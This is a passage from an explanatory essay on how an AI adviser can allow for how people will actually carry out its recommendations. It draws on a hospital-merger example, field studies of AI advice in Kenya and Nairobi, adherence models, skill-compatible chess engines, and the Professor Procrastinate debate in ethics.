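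The hospital merger requires far fewer than 70 agreements, so the adviser can estimate each one separately. Suppose it estimates an 80 percent chance that the board provides the £2 million, a 90 percent chance that the board approves the 14 nursing posts, an 85 percent chance that the nursing director fills them before winter, and an 80 percent chance that the surgeons reschedule their operations. Multiplying these gives a 49 percent chance that all four happen.

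Suppose the wait is again four hours if everything is in place and seven if anything is missing. The expected wait under the merger is then 5.53 hours, slightly longer than the 5.5 hours under the morning discharges.

But the board decides on both the money and the posts, and if it provides the money, it will almost certainly approve the posts too. The adviser should therefore use the chance that the board approves the posts given that it has provided the money. If that chance is 99 percent, the chance that everything arrives rises to 54 percent and the expected wait falls to 5.38 hours, so the merger now looks better.

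The two results lie on opposite sides of five and a half hours, but both are within about seven minutes of it. Nobody can know the surgeons' probability to within a few percentage points before speaking to them. The adviser should therefore report that the two plans are about equal on current information, and that the surgeons' answer could decide between them. Reporting only the figure of 5.38 hours would suggest more certainty than the adviser has.

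The adviser should also work out what would happen if each item were missing. If the surgeons keep their old schedules, the new unit may still help a little. If half the nurses are missing, the unit makes the wait longer. A plan that only loses some of its benefit when one agreement fails is safer than a plan that then does harm, even if both are equally likely to go perfectly.

### Starting from the people who must act

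The quality of these estimates depends on the list of things to estimate. Planners usually draw up that list from the top down, starting with what the board wants and then setting out what each level below it should do. Elmore (1979), in *Backward mapping*, proposed the opposite order, because planning from the top assumes that the people there control what happens below.

Backward mapping starts with the behaviour that has to change, at the point where staff deal with the public. The planner then moves up the organisation one level at a time, asking what the people at each level can do to affect that behaviour and what they would need in order to do it.

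In the hospital, the mapping might begin at four in the afternoon with a nurse in the emergency department whose patient needs a bed upstairs. The patient in that bed is still waiting for a doctor to sign the discharge papers and for the pharmacy to send some medicines. The ward manager can get the patient ready but cannot tell the doctors when to do their rounds, though the medical director can. The pharmacy could send the medicines sooner if it had another pharmacist in the mornings, and the board could pay for one.

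By the time the board sees this mapping, it has led to a request for a pharmacist and an earlier ward round. It may also show that the merger's 14 nurses would spend much of their time waiting for the same signatures. An AI system that works from bed counts and staffing tables could miss this, because the data would show that a bed is occupied but not why.

Backward mapping can lead planners to drop a goal that the staff dislike, if they ask only what the present staff can easily do. World Airways would hardly have proposed hiring the long-term unemployed if someone had begun by asking its managers what would help them. Some policies exist because the people who carry them out would not otherwise change. The adviser can keep the board's goal fixed and use backward mapping to find the obstacles to it.

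Another way to find gaps is to imagine that the plan has already failed and write an account of how it happened. An AI system can write dozens of these in minutes. Ward managers and surgeons can then pick out the ones that sound familiar.

### A checklist for perfect implementation

The policy scholars Brian Hogwood and Lewis Gunn listed ten conditions for perfect implementation in their 1984 book *Policy Analysis for the Real World*. They didn't expect any real programme to meet all ten. An adviser can use the list to decide where to look for trouble, by checking which conditions a programme fails to meet. The right-hand column applies the list to the merger.

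| Condition | What to check in the hospital |
|---|---|
| Outside circumstances do not cripple the plan | Whether a bad flu season would fill the beds that the new unit needs |
| There is enough time and money | Whether the £2 million and the start date are realistic |
| The right combination of resources is there at each stage | Whether the nurses arrive before the old wards close |
| The plan has a sound theory of cause and effect | Whether merging the wards really frees beds sooner |
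| Few steps separate the cause from the effect | How many people must act before a free bed shortens anyone's wait |
| The executors depend little on other organisations or departments | What the unit needs from the surgeons and the pharmacy |
| Everyone understands the objectives and agrees on them | Whether the surgeons care as much about emergency waits as the board does |
| The plan sets out every task in the right order | Who closes which ward, and on what day |
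| Communication and coordination are perfect | How soon the emergency department learns that a bed is free |
| Those in charge can obtain full compliance | Whether anyone can require the surgeons to change their schedules |

Some unmet conditions matter much more than others, so an adviser should not simply count how many a plan meets. The Dardanelles plan of January 1915, for example, had detailed orders for the ships, but Kitchener had not agreed to provide an army. If the fourth condition fails, as when merging wards does not free beds, carrying out the plan better will not make it work, and the fault lies with the advice.

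In their conditions, Hogwood and Gunn also say little about the people who do the work. CSUN's *Implementation Issues for Programs and Standards* has a longer list, which covers whether those people have suitable training and motivation, including adequate pay. It also covers whether watchdog groups and the people affected can help check that a programme is carried out properly. For the hospital, that might mean letting patients' representatives see the waiting times each month.

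### AI advice to small businesses in Kenya

An adviser can use a checklist to decide what to ask, but needs evidence of what people have done with similar advice to estimate probabilities. The Nellis trial provides no such evidence, because nobody carried out the plans. Researchers have followed AI advice through to its results in business, science and medicine, and found quite different obstacles in each.

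Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, ran an experiment with 640 small-business owners in Kenya, whose businesses ranged from poultry farms to internet cafés. They randomly assigned 322 owners to receive an AI assistant, which used OpenAI's GPT-4 to answer questions over WhatsApp, and the other 318 to receive a standard business guide. The assistant usually offered three to five suggestions, with reasons and some detail on how to carry them out. The researchers surveyed everyone three times before the assistant was available and four times in the about two months afterwards, and combined revenue and profit into one measure of performance.

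The researchers could not detect an average effect of the AI assistant on business performance, but the results differed by how well businesses had done beforehand. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the published version of the study, reports that the assistant made businesses in the weaker half do nearly 10 percent worse, while those in the stronger half may have gained more than 15 percent.

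The loss among weaker businesses is better established than the gain among stronger ones. After correcting for the number of comparisons they made, Otis and colleagues report a *p*-value of 0.02 for the loss and 0.09 for the gain. A *p*-value is the probability of a result at least this large if the assistant had no effect, so the gain could more easily be chance. The difference between the two groups also has a corrected *p*-value of 0.02. Owners reported their own revenue and profit, and two months is too short to show whether the changes lasted.

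In the 2024 draft, the researchers at first thought the cause was that weaker owners had asked for help with harder problems, but later analysis did not support this. A program they trained to tell the two groups apart did no better than guessing, whether it used the owners' questions or the assistant's answers. Both groups received a similar mix of advice, with an average of just under 24 suggestions each.

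Weaker and stronger owners acted on different advice. Weaker owners who had the assistant were more likely to report cutting prices, offering discounts and spending on advertising. Stronger owners more often described changes that suited their own business. One began renting out gaming accessories in an internet café, and another found a power source for blackouts.

The owners' choice of which suggestions to follow therefore seems to be the main reason for the gap between the two groups. The advice was also partly to blame, since choosing badly would have done little harm if every suggestion had been good. The evidence about how owners chose is weaker than the evidence about performance. It comes from an exploratory analysis of what owners wrote about their businesses, which can't fully distinguish choosing the wrong idea from carrying out a reasonable one badly.

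The result counts against the cautious practice of listing options and leaving the choice to the reader. An inexperienced owner given 24 suggestions has to choose among them, which is the hardest part of the adviser's job. In *The Real AI Divide Isn't Who Uses It Most*, the HBS AI Institute at Harvard Business School concludes that companies should train people to tell good AI advice from bad and to test it before acting. An assistant could also rank its suggestions for the particular business and leave out the generic ones, though the experiment did not test whether that would help.

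Later work has not settled how widely the Kenyan result applies. *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026), a research review, describes scattered studies that found both good and bad effects, and proposes a framework for when AI expands or erodes an entrepreneur's abilities.

### Research ideas before and after the work

In Kenya, the people who received the advice chose what to do with it. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, removed that choice by randomly assigning each of 43 researchers an idea to carry out. Each idea was in the researcher's preferred area of language-technology research. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas and an AI system had produced 24, but the researchers did not know where their idea came from. They had three months to run the experiments and write a short paper, and spent an average of 103 hours on the work.

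Other experts had already scored the written ideas. A new group of 58 reviewers then scored the finished projects, again without knowing which ideas came from AI. The table gives the average scores out of ten.

| | Human ideas, on paper | Human ideas, carried out | AI ideas, on paper | AI ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
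| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every measure before they were carried out, but lower on every measure afterwards. Their scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas. When Si and colleagues counted each project once, however, the difference between the finished human and AI projects was not statistically significant on any measure, so the results show that the AI ideas lost their lead but not that they ended up worse.

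Poor execution is an unlikely explanation. Reviewers rated the projects almost equally for faithfulness to the original idea (6.48 for human ideas and 6.42 for AI ideas) and gave both groups the same average score for code quality. The researchers made about three changes to each idea, mostly to details such as datasets, and Si and colleagues did not allow substantial changes to the method. Researchers working on AI ideas spent less time, 94 hours compared with 113 for human ideas, but reported knowing the topic slightly better.

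The AI ideas were harder to carry out in one respect, because six of them called for people, such as native speakers of several languages, to judge the results. Si and colleagues replaced these people with automatic scoring to save time and money. Reviewers had liked one of the ideas on paper largely because it used native speakers, and a later reviewer criticised the project for lacking human judges. A plan that assumes resources nobody has promised can lose its main strength in this way. But even when all six ideas were left out, the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly further than those of the human ideas.

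The ideas, and how people judged them beforehand, explain most of this. Reviewers of the written ideas often assumed that the method would work, and some wrote that their scores depended on it. Reviewers who saw the results could tell when a method barely beat a simple alternative or cost too much to run, and they noticed missing comparisons that the first reviewers had rarely mentioned. On most measures, an idea's score before execution was only weakly related to its score afterward.

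The way the AI system chose its ideas may have made this worse. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), it generated 4,000 rough ideas for each topic and ranked them in a tournament. If the ranking is imperfect, many of the winners will be overrated. The same could happen with the Air Force tools that rank hundreds of courses of action for each problem. When an adviser picks the best-looking of many plans, the result will probably fall short of the forecast, so the adviser should lower the forecast before comparing the plan with one that people have already tried.

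These figures come from ideas for prompting language models and from an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. Such ideas are cheap to test, and newer models may produce better ones. Research since then has mostly examined ideas without carrying them out. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026), for instance, compares the range of AI-generated ideas with the range in published papers. Si and colleagues suggest feeding the results of finished experiments back into the system so that it learns which of its ideas work. A hospital could do the same with the results of its past plans.

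### Advice to clinicians in Nairobi

In February 2024, Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, gave its clinicians an AI tool called AI Consult, which commented on a patient's case when the clinician clicked a button. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that Penda's staff checked 100 of the tool's replies, rated 85 of them four or five out of five, and found none harmful. But clinicians used the tool in only about 60 percent of visits and often did not act on correct advice.

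Penda redesigned how the advice reached clinicians. From January 2025 the tool ran in the background of every visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal. Green meant no concern, and clinicians could choose whether to open a yellow warning. They had to read and acknowledge a red warning before continuing, but could still reject the advice.

Penda took several attempts to get the timing right. It first tried checking each case as the patient left for the laboratory or the pharmacy. By then the clinician had often told the patient what would happen next, and taking it back was awkward. The final version checked each part of the record as soon as the clinician moved on to the next part. Penda also chose a fast model over slower ones that reason for longer, because late advice is hard to use. When early versions showed too many red warnings about missing details in the patient's history, Penda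 relaxed the threshold so that clinicians would not start to ignore them.

Penda then gave the new version to about half of its clinicians and compared 39,849 visits across 15 clinics. Independent doctors who reviewed the records found that clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. That is roughly one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. The effect grew once Penda began actively encouraging clinicians to use the tool. Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits that started with a red warning fell from 45 to 35 percent, which suggests that they were learning to avoid the mistakes.

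Follow-up calls to patients showed less benefit. Of the patients whose clinicians had the tool, 3.8 percent said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent of the others, and the difference was not statistically significant. Most primary care patients recover anyway, so such calls may miss a real benefit. But the doctors judged written records, so some of the improvement they found may come from clinicians writing fuller notes. The researchers worked for Penda, Nairobi County, and OpenAI, which made the underlying model, so an independent trial would be valuable.

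Good advice was necessary, but execution best explains why the second version did more than the first. Penda changed when the advice arrived and made it harder to overlook, then worked with clinicians to increase its use. The two versions were not compared in a controlled experiment, so nobody can say how much each change contributed.

An adviser should be careful about applying Penda's numbers to a larger plan. Clinicians used the tool in 60 percent of visits, but adherence, the share of a recommendation that people follow in practice, must have been lower because clinicians sometimes read the advice and did nothing. The hospital merger also needs several people to act over several months, while a clinician who accepts a warning about an unnecessary antibiotic can remove the drug from the prescription at once.

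## Choosing which plan to recommend

Once an adviser has estimated how people will carry out each plan, it can recommend the plan that would be best if everybody did their part, or the plan that will do best given what people are likely to do. The example below shows how much these choices can differ. Plan A is ambitious, plan B is modest, and the values are round numbers on an arbitrary scale.

| | With full resources | With half the resources |
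|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 100 | −40 |
| Plan B | 50 | 30 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

Let *p* be the probability that full resources arrive, and suppose that otherwise only half of them do. On average, Plan A is then worth 100*p* − 40(1 − *p*), or 140*p* − 40, and Plan B is worth 50*p* + 30(1 − *p*), or 20*p* + 30. A beats B only if *p* is above about 0.58. At *p* = 0.5, for example, A is worth 30 and B is worth 40.

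Plan A is better than doing nothing when *p* is above about 0.29. When *p* is between 0.29 and 0.58, a board that has heard only about Plan A would be right to approve it, but Plan B would be better. An adviser that checks only whether its preferred plan is worth doing can therefore give bad advice even if its assessment of that plan is correct.

Overestimating *p* by 0.1 adds 14 points to A and only 2 to B, so optimism about execution favours the ambitious plan. The calculation also uses the same *p* for both plans, although a modest plan usually needs fewer resources and is more likely to get them. If B has a 90 percent chance of full resources, it is worth 48 points, and A needs about a 63 percent chance of full resources to match it.

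### Advice that people follow only some of the time

Sometimes the resources arrive, but the people carrying out the plan follow the advice only some of the time and otherwise follow their old habits. In *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022) worked out what an algorithm should recommend to such people.

They used a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of decisions made in sequence. At each step the decision-maker is in some state, such as a patient's condition, and chooses an action. The action brings a reward and leads to another state, sometimes partly by chance. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. A policy's return is the expected total of its discounted rewards.

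The model has two policies, the one that the algorithm recommends and the one that people already follow. It combines them using the adherence level *θ*, the probability that somebody follows the advice at any given step:

policy carried out = *θ* × recommended policy + (1 − *θ*) × existing practice

Most planning software in effect assumes that *θ* is 1. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet instead looked for the recommendation that gives the highest return after people have mixed it with their existing practice.

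Their smallest example has five states. The table shows the reward in each state and where each policy goes next.

| State | Reward per step | Existing practice | Ideal plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | 0 | Go to 3 | Go to 2 |
| 2 | 0.1 | Go to 5 | Go to 4 |
| 3 | 0 | Go to 4 | Go to 5 |
| 4 (good ending) | 1 | Stay | Stay |
| 5 (bad ending) | 0 | Stay | Stay |

State 2 could be a new treatment that doctors are not used to prescribing. Their habits would lead to a bad ending there, but nobody has noticed because existing practice never reaches state 2. Similarly, the ideal plan gives the wrong instruction for state 3, but this does no harm as long as everyone follows the plan and never enters state 3.

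With a discount factor of 0.5, existing practice earns 0.50 by reaching the good ending after two steps. The ideal plan also collects the 0.1 in state 2, which is worth 0.05 after one step's delay, so it returns 0.55 if people follow it fully.

Now suppose that they follow it 90 percent of the time. Four things can happen.

| At the first choice | At the second choice | Probability | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
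| Follow the plan | Follow the plan | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| Follow the plan | Follow habit | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Follow habit | Follow the plan | 0.09 | 0 |
| Follow habit | Follow habit | 0.01 | 0.50 |

The average return is 0.455, which is lower than if the algorithm had recommended nothing new. The mixture reaches the bad ending 18 percent of the time, although neither policy ever reaches it alone. The ideal plan beats existing practice only when adherence is above 95 percent. The return is lowest, at about 0.27, when people follow the plan a little less than half the time.

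Part of this loss is easy to avoid. If the plan also gives the right instruction for state 3, it breaks even at 90 percent adherence instead of 95. An adviser should therefore include instructions for situations that arise only if someone departs from the plan. For the hospital merger, that means telling the wards what to do if the surgeons keep their old schedules.

The harm comes from switching between the two policies partway through. If people had a 90 percent chance of adopting the whole plan and otherwise kept all of their existing practice, the expected return would be 0.545. Partial adoption is also the problem with Plan A, since providing half the resources leads to an outcome of −40, compared with zero if the plan is refused outright.

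Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also proved that, at any adherence level strictly between 0 and 100 percent, recommending the ideal plan can do worse than existing practice by an arbitrarily large amount, depending on the decision problem. The five-state example can show this if the discount factor is close to 1, so that the harm from a bad ending counts almost as much in later periods for a long time. At a discount factor of 0.99, the ideal plan would gain about 0.1 over existing practice if it were followed fully, but with 90 percent adherence it loses about 17.6.

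This result covers the worst case, and the total loss grows because the loss continues for so long. In the five-state example, the ideal plan loses at most half of what existing practice would have earned, whatever the discount factor.

Partial adherence can also help. Suppose that state 5 gives a reward of 2 per step instead of 0. The habit of going from state 2 to state 5 then becomes good, and so does the plan's instruction to go there from state 3. With a discount factor of 0.5, existing practice still returns 0.50 and the plan 0.55, but following the plan half the time returns 0.775 because each policy supplies a good choice that the other lacks.

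But this can happen only when neither policy is the best available. Here the best policy goes from state 1 to state 2 to state 5, for a return of 1.05. An adviser that expects people to improve on its plan should find out what they know and change the plan.

### When adherence should change the advice

In some problems, partial adherence makes advice less useful without changing which advice is best. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that this holds when each decision brings its own reward and does not affect the next one, as with a series of unrelated patients. If a clinician ignores a good warning about one patient, that does not make the next warning harmful. The AI tool in the Nairobi clinics could therefore recommend the right treatment for each patient, even though clinicians often did something else.

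The hospital merger is different because its steps depend on one another. Closing the old wards is a good step only if the nurses for the new unit arrive. When the failure of a later step can make an earlier one a mistake, the adviser should consider how each plan is likely to be carried out before choosing one.

Existing practice matters too, because people fall back on it when they depart from the plan. In one simulation, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet modelled a patient whose health could worsen and who could receive a low, medium or high dose of a drug. The ideal policy was a low dose in the two mildest states and a high dose in the three most severe. The table shows how much adherence this policy needed to remain the best recommendation, and how much worse it could perform than advice that allowed for partial adherence.

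| Existing practice | Ideal policy stays best above | Largest loss from recommending it anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Always a low dose | 82% adherence | 6.5% |
| Always a medium dose | 51% adherence | 1.0% |
| Always a high dose | 20% adherence | Close to 0 |

A second simulation concerned when to repair a machine. If the existing practice was never to repair it, the ideal policy stayed best only above 88 percent adherence and could lose up to 13 percent. These are stylised problems with made-up rewards, so the percentages will not apply to a real hospital. But an adviser can still ask, about any plan, how much damage people would do if they went back to their usual habits halfway through.

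An adviser seldom knows the adherence level precisely, but it may not need to, because the best recommendation changes only at certain thresholds, such as 0.58 for the choice between A and B. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that if the adviser knows only a range for adherence, planning for the lowest value in that range gives the best guaranteed result. This advice never does worse than existing practice, as long as the model is right and adherence is no lower than the adviser assumed.

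If the adviser thinks *p* is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.9, planning for the lowest value leads it to recommend B, even though A would be better over most of that range. This caution makes sense when a bad result would be hard to recover from. Otherwise the adviser could use its best single estimate, or find out more before recommending anything.

In the model, adherence is also fixed, whatever the algorithm recommends, though people are probably more willing to follow advice that is close to what they already do. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet sketch a version in which adherence depends on the recommended action, but they doubt that anyone could solve a version in which trust and advice keep changing in response to each other.

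### Overrides in shops and warehouses

Field studies show that people in business often don't follow the recommendations they are given. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite an experiment by Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha at a retailer of replacement car parts. Merchants overrode a data-driven tool 71 percent of the time, and the overrides reduced profitability by 5.8 percent.

The merchants' overrides raised profitability for products in their growth stage and lowered it for products in decline. This is probably because there was little past data on the newer products, so the merchants had information that the tool lacked. An adviser could record which kinds of override turn out well and defer to the merchants on new products, rather than treat every override as disobedience.

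In a study of Alibaba's warehouses, also cited by Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, Sun and colleagues went further and changed an algorithm's advice to workers about which size of box to use for each order. The algorithm did not account for items that fold or compress, so workers could sometimes use a smaller box than it recommended. At other times they chose a larger one, perhaps because it was easier to pack.

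Sun and colleagues identified the orders for which workers were more than 50 percent likely to overrule the algorithm, and changed its recommendations for those orders. Departures from the advice fell by 19.3 percent and packing time by 4.5 percent.

The fall in packing time is the more important result, because any adviser can raise adherence by pandering, recommending what people were going to do anyway. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet likewise aim to improve outcomes rather than to raise adherence for its own sake. If a hospital's AI system has begun to recommend smaller plans, the hospital could check whether waits have fallen as well as whether the board approves more of the system's proposals.

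### Chess engines with weak partners

Chess allows a cleaner test, because researchers can measure both how good a move is and how well a weaker player follows it up. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) built chess engines that had to play each game jointly with a much weaker partner.

The experiments started from a strong engine, a small version of the open-source program Leela, which is modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero. The weak partner was Maia, a program that imitates human players of a chosen level. The experiments mostly used the version of Maia trained on games by players rated 1100 on the website Lichess, who are better than only about a fifth of players there.

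The experiments used two set-ups, and in both, each side paired a strong chess engine with a weak one. In the tag-team game, a coin toss before every move decided which partner would make it, and the partners could not consult. In "hand and brain", the strong engine chose the type of piece to move, such as a knight, and the weak one chose the actual move. The second set-up is closer to giving advice, because the strong engine narrows the options and its partner acts.

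Hamade and colleagues built three kinds of engine for these games. The first added a search of future positions to Maia, and the search was based on everyone playing like Maia. The second looked a short way ahead and chose the move with the best average result, allowing for what its partner might do. The third was a version of Leela retrained on team games. The table shows each engine's score as a percentage, counting a draw as half a win. In the team games, every engine had Maia as its partner and played against Leela partnered with another Maia.

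| Strong partner | Tag team | Hand and brain | Alone against Leela in ordinary chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia with search | 56.5 | 60.0 | 0.5 |
| Look-ahead engine | 66.5 | 56.5 | 14.0 (tag-team version) |
| Retrained Leela | 55.0 | 55.0 | 12.5 (tag-team version), 4.5 (hand-and-brain version) |
| Maia, unchanged | 7.5 | 27.5 | 0.0 |

All three new engines beat Leela in the team games and lost badly to it in ordinary chess. The searching version of Maia rarely took a point from Leela one-on-one but scored 60 percent as the "brain". The result in the bottom row rules out the idea that a weak partner simply plays better alongside another weak player.

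In the tag-team games, the look-ahead engine played slightly worse moves than Leela, but its partner's better moves more than made up for the difference. The engine's own moves gave up an average of 1.37 percentage points of winning chances, compared with 1.16 for Leela's. Its partner gave up 3.37 points per move, compared with 4.21 for Leela's partner.

Some of the advantage came from opponents' mistakes. The look-ahead engine also created positions that the weak player on the opposing team misplayed, and the retrained Leela showed no clear sign of helping its partner's next move. A hospital adviser has no opposing team to trick, so the win rates overstate how much it could gain by choosing plans that hospital staff can follow.

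Hamade and colleagues also tested a "brain" that always agreed with its partner, by letting Maia choose every move alone. Maia scored 40 percent against Leela and its Maia partner, so leaving everything to the weak partner did not work, although making allowance for it did.

The engines needed a fairly accurate picture of their partners. When models of 23 individual players replaced the generic Maia, the look-ahead engine's median score was 53.3 percent, and it was clearly ahead with 18 of them. When the partner was a weakened version of Stockfish, which plays at a similar strength to Maia but in a very different style, engines designed for Maia lost. An adviser that has learned how one hospital carries out plans should not assume that another will do it the same way.

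All of these partners were programs, and the experiment did not show that the engines help people. But the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said that when he plays as the brain, he often picks weaker moves that suit his partner.

### Professor Procrastinate

Philosophers have argued since the 1970s over whether a person's likely failings affect what they ought to do. Their standard case is Professor Procrastinate. Holly Smith, then publishing as Holly Goldman, devised the original version in 1978, and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter discussed it in an influential 1986 paper.

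In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), a graduate student asks Procrastinate to review a paper before a job talk. If she agrees and writes the review, the student will get a first-rate job offer. If she declines, the student will ask somebody else, receive mediocre comments and get a second-rate offer. If she agrees but never writes the review, the student will get no offer. Procrastinate is able to write the review, but she would not write it if she agreed to.

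Actualists hold that Procrastinate ought to decline, because declining would actually lead to a better outcome than agreeing would. Possibilists hold that she ought to agree, because agreeing is part of the best course of action open to her. Agreeing corresponds to plan A in the earlier example, and declining to plan B.

The main complaint against actualism is that it excuses people too easily. On this view, Procrastinate escapes a duty to help her student merely because she is the kind of person who would neglect it, even if she planned the neglect in advance. A board that habitually underfunds plans could be excused in the same way if its advisers responded by never proposing anything that needed full funding.

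Possibilism is harder to defend when the stakes are high. If the student would die, rather than lose a job, because Procrastinate broke her promise, possibilists still have to hold that she ought to agree, even though everyone knows she will not write the review. They usually reply that she has two obligations. She ought to agree and write the review, but given that she will not write it, she ought to decline.

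Much of the dispute between actualists and possibilists doesn't arise for an adviser. Woodard points out in *What's wrong with possibilism* that if Smith has to decide now and Jones will act later, both camps agree that Smith should consider what Jones would in fact do. They disagree only when Smith himself will act later. Since the board and the surgeons are not the adviser, both camps would have it consider what those people will probably do when it chooses its recommendation.

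Under some moral theories, people should act as if others will play their part. Woodard's example is rule consequentialism, which requires following the rules that would have the best results if people generally adopted them. But he notes that its leading versions allow exceptions to prevent disasters. Even under these versions, an adviser should not recommend closing two wards if it is confident that the replacement will open without enough staff.

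The dispute also arises when the board asks what it ought to do itself. The board will decide on the funding later, so it is in the same position as Procrastinate. Suppose it asks whether A is the best plan, and the adviser, expecting the board to underfund A, answers that B is best. Possibilists will regard that answer as untrue. The possibilist Fred Feldman accepted that in such cases the best advice may be false. In a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he imagines a child who always does the opposite of what he is told. If lives depend on the child turning right, nobody should tell him to turn right.

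An AI system should not apply Feldman's rule when advising boards. Unlike the child, a board can use an honest explanation, and it may know more than the adviser about its own budget. An adviser that misstates which plan is best prevents the board from correcting a mistaken forecast. If the true chance of full funding is 0.8 but the adviser believes it is 0.5, a board that hears only about B gets 46 points instead of 72.

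### Stating both plans

Jackson and Pargetter's view suggests an alternative. They were actualists, but they separated how to value options from which options to compare. Which options to compare "depends on exactly which question you want the answer to", according to a passage quoted in the blog post *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009). If the question is whether Procrastinate should agree to write the review, the answer is no, but if it is which whole course of action she should take, the answer is to agree and write it.

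She can't follow both answers, but Jackson and Pargetter did not think this left her trapped. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), another post, quotes them as saying that she ought to decline only because she would not write the review. If she agreed and wrote it, that reason would no longer hold. Similarly, a board that fully funds A removes the reason for choosing B.

Other philosophers have reached similar positions. Timmerman describes a "practical ought" that takes a person's shortcomings into account, alongside the ordinary moral ought. So an adviser does not have to settle the dispute before giving advice. It can tell the board that plan A is best with full funding, but that plan B is better if only half the funding will arrive.

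Suppose that in the numerical example *p* is 0.5 and the board can find out whether full resources are available before it commits. It would choose A in the half of cases where they are, for 100 points, and B in the other half, for 30. The average would be 65 points, compared with 40 for always choosing B and 30 for always choosing A.

The board might not use the information that way. Like Procrastinate, it may agree to the ambitious plan because it sincerely expects to do its part. Suppose that with probability *s* the board checks its resources and chooses accordingly, and otherwise picks A. Stating both plans is then worth 65*s* + 30(1 − *s*), which is more than 40 only if *s* is above about 0.29. That is a fairly low threshold, but *s* may be even lower for a board that has approved and then underfunded its last five projects.

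Philosophers whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls securitists offer a useful test. They hold that a person's future failings should count only if that person cannot now prevent them. If the board can transfer the whole £2 million to the new unit at today's meeting, its habit of cutting budgets in spring is no reason to choose B. But if a later board could take the money back, the adviser should count that risk even if today's members are sincere.

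The adviser should still say which plan it recommends. Jackson and Pargetter's critics complain that giving two answers to two questions leaves a person without guidance, and a board given two plans and no recommendation could complain of the same thing. The experience of small-business owners in Kenya, who had to choose among many suggestions, shows what can go wrong. At *p* = 0.5, the adviser could write: "We recommend B. If you can commit the full resources before work starts, we recommend A instead, because it would do twice as much good. With half the resources, A would do harm."

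Presenting both plans also partly answers the complaint that actualism excuses people for failing to do what they could. The board can see that the best plan is worth 100 with full resources and 30 with half, so it knows how much its own funding decision affects the outcome. An adviser that recommended B without mentioning the other plan would have hidden this from the board.

Executors who use their own unreliability to get their way are harder to deal with. Surgeons who dislike the merger could announce that they will ignore the new schedules. The adviser would have to lower its estimate for A and might then recommend B, which would give the surgeons a veto nobody granted them. If the adviser ignored the threat, patients could wait longer. The adviser can tell the board that A depends on the surgeons following the new schedules, and how much worse A would turn out if they refused. The medical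 director may be able to change their minds, and the adviser can then revise its estimate.

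## Deciding how strongly to argue for it

An adviser with a recommendation can state it once or press for it. Pressing can make things worse even when it succeeds, as plans A and B from the previous section show. Suppose again that full resources arrive with probability 0.5, so that A is worth 30 on average and B is worth 40. If the adviser recommends A once, the board adopts A with probability 0.4 and otherwise adopts B. If the adviser presses, the probability that the board adopts A rises to 0.8.

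| | Chance that the board adopts A | Chance of full resources for A | Value of A | Expected value overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The adviser does not press | 0.4 | 0.5 | 30 | 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 40 = 36 |
| Pressing wins approval only | 0.8 | 0.5 | 30 | 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 40 = 32 |
| Pressing also wins commitment | 0.8 | 0.7 | 58 | 0.8 × 58 + 0.2 × 40 = 54.4 |

Pressing loses four points if it wins only votes, but gains more than 18 if it also persuades the board to set the money aside. It breaks even when it raises the chance of full resources from 0.5 to about 0.54, so a small effect on commitment can justify it. The adviser therefore needs to find out whether its advocacy secures resources or only approval. It may be tempted to get approval first and hope the resources follow, as CIA planners did with the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961.

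The boards that need persuading may also be the least committed. Suppose boards that adopt A without pressure provide full resources half the time, but those that adopt it only under pressure do so 30 percent of the time. A is then worth 2 points with the reluctant boards, and pressing for A lowers the overall value from 36 to 20.8.

The result also depends on what the board would do if it rejected A. If it would do nothing, pressing for A raises the expected value from 12 to 24, even if pressing has no effect on resources. An adviser that compares its plan only with inaction will therefore press too often.

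### What champions achieve

The main evidence for arguing strongly comes from research on innovation champions, people who promote a new product or method far beyond what their job requires. Donald Schön started this research in 1963 by claiming that a new idea "either finds a champion or dies". *Towards a deeper understanding of how champions influence the allocation of resources* (Rutten, Doree and Halman, 2019) reviews the work that followed.

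Project SAPPHO, published in 1974, examined 43 pairs of innovations to see how successes differed from failures. Innovations with a champion were more likely to succeed commercially. But SAPPHO defined a champion as someone who had made "a decisive contribution" by promoting the innovation. People seldom credit anyone with a decisive contribution to a failure, so the definition may have produced some of the link between champions and success.

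In 1990, Jane Howell and Christopher Higgins compared champions with non-champions in 28 information technology innovations. The champions took more risks, tried to influence people more often and used a greater variety of tactics. These findings do not show that the champions' projects turned out better.

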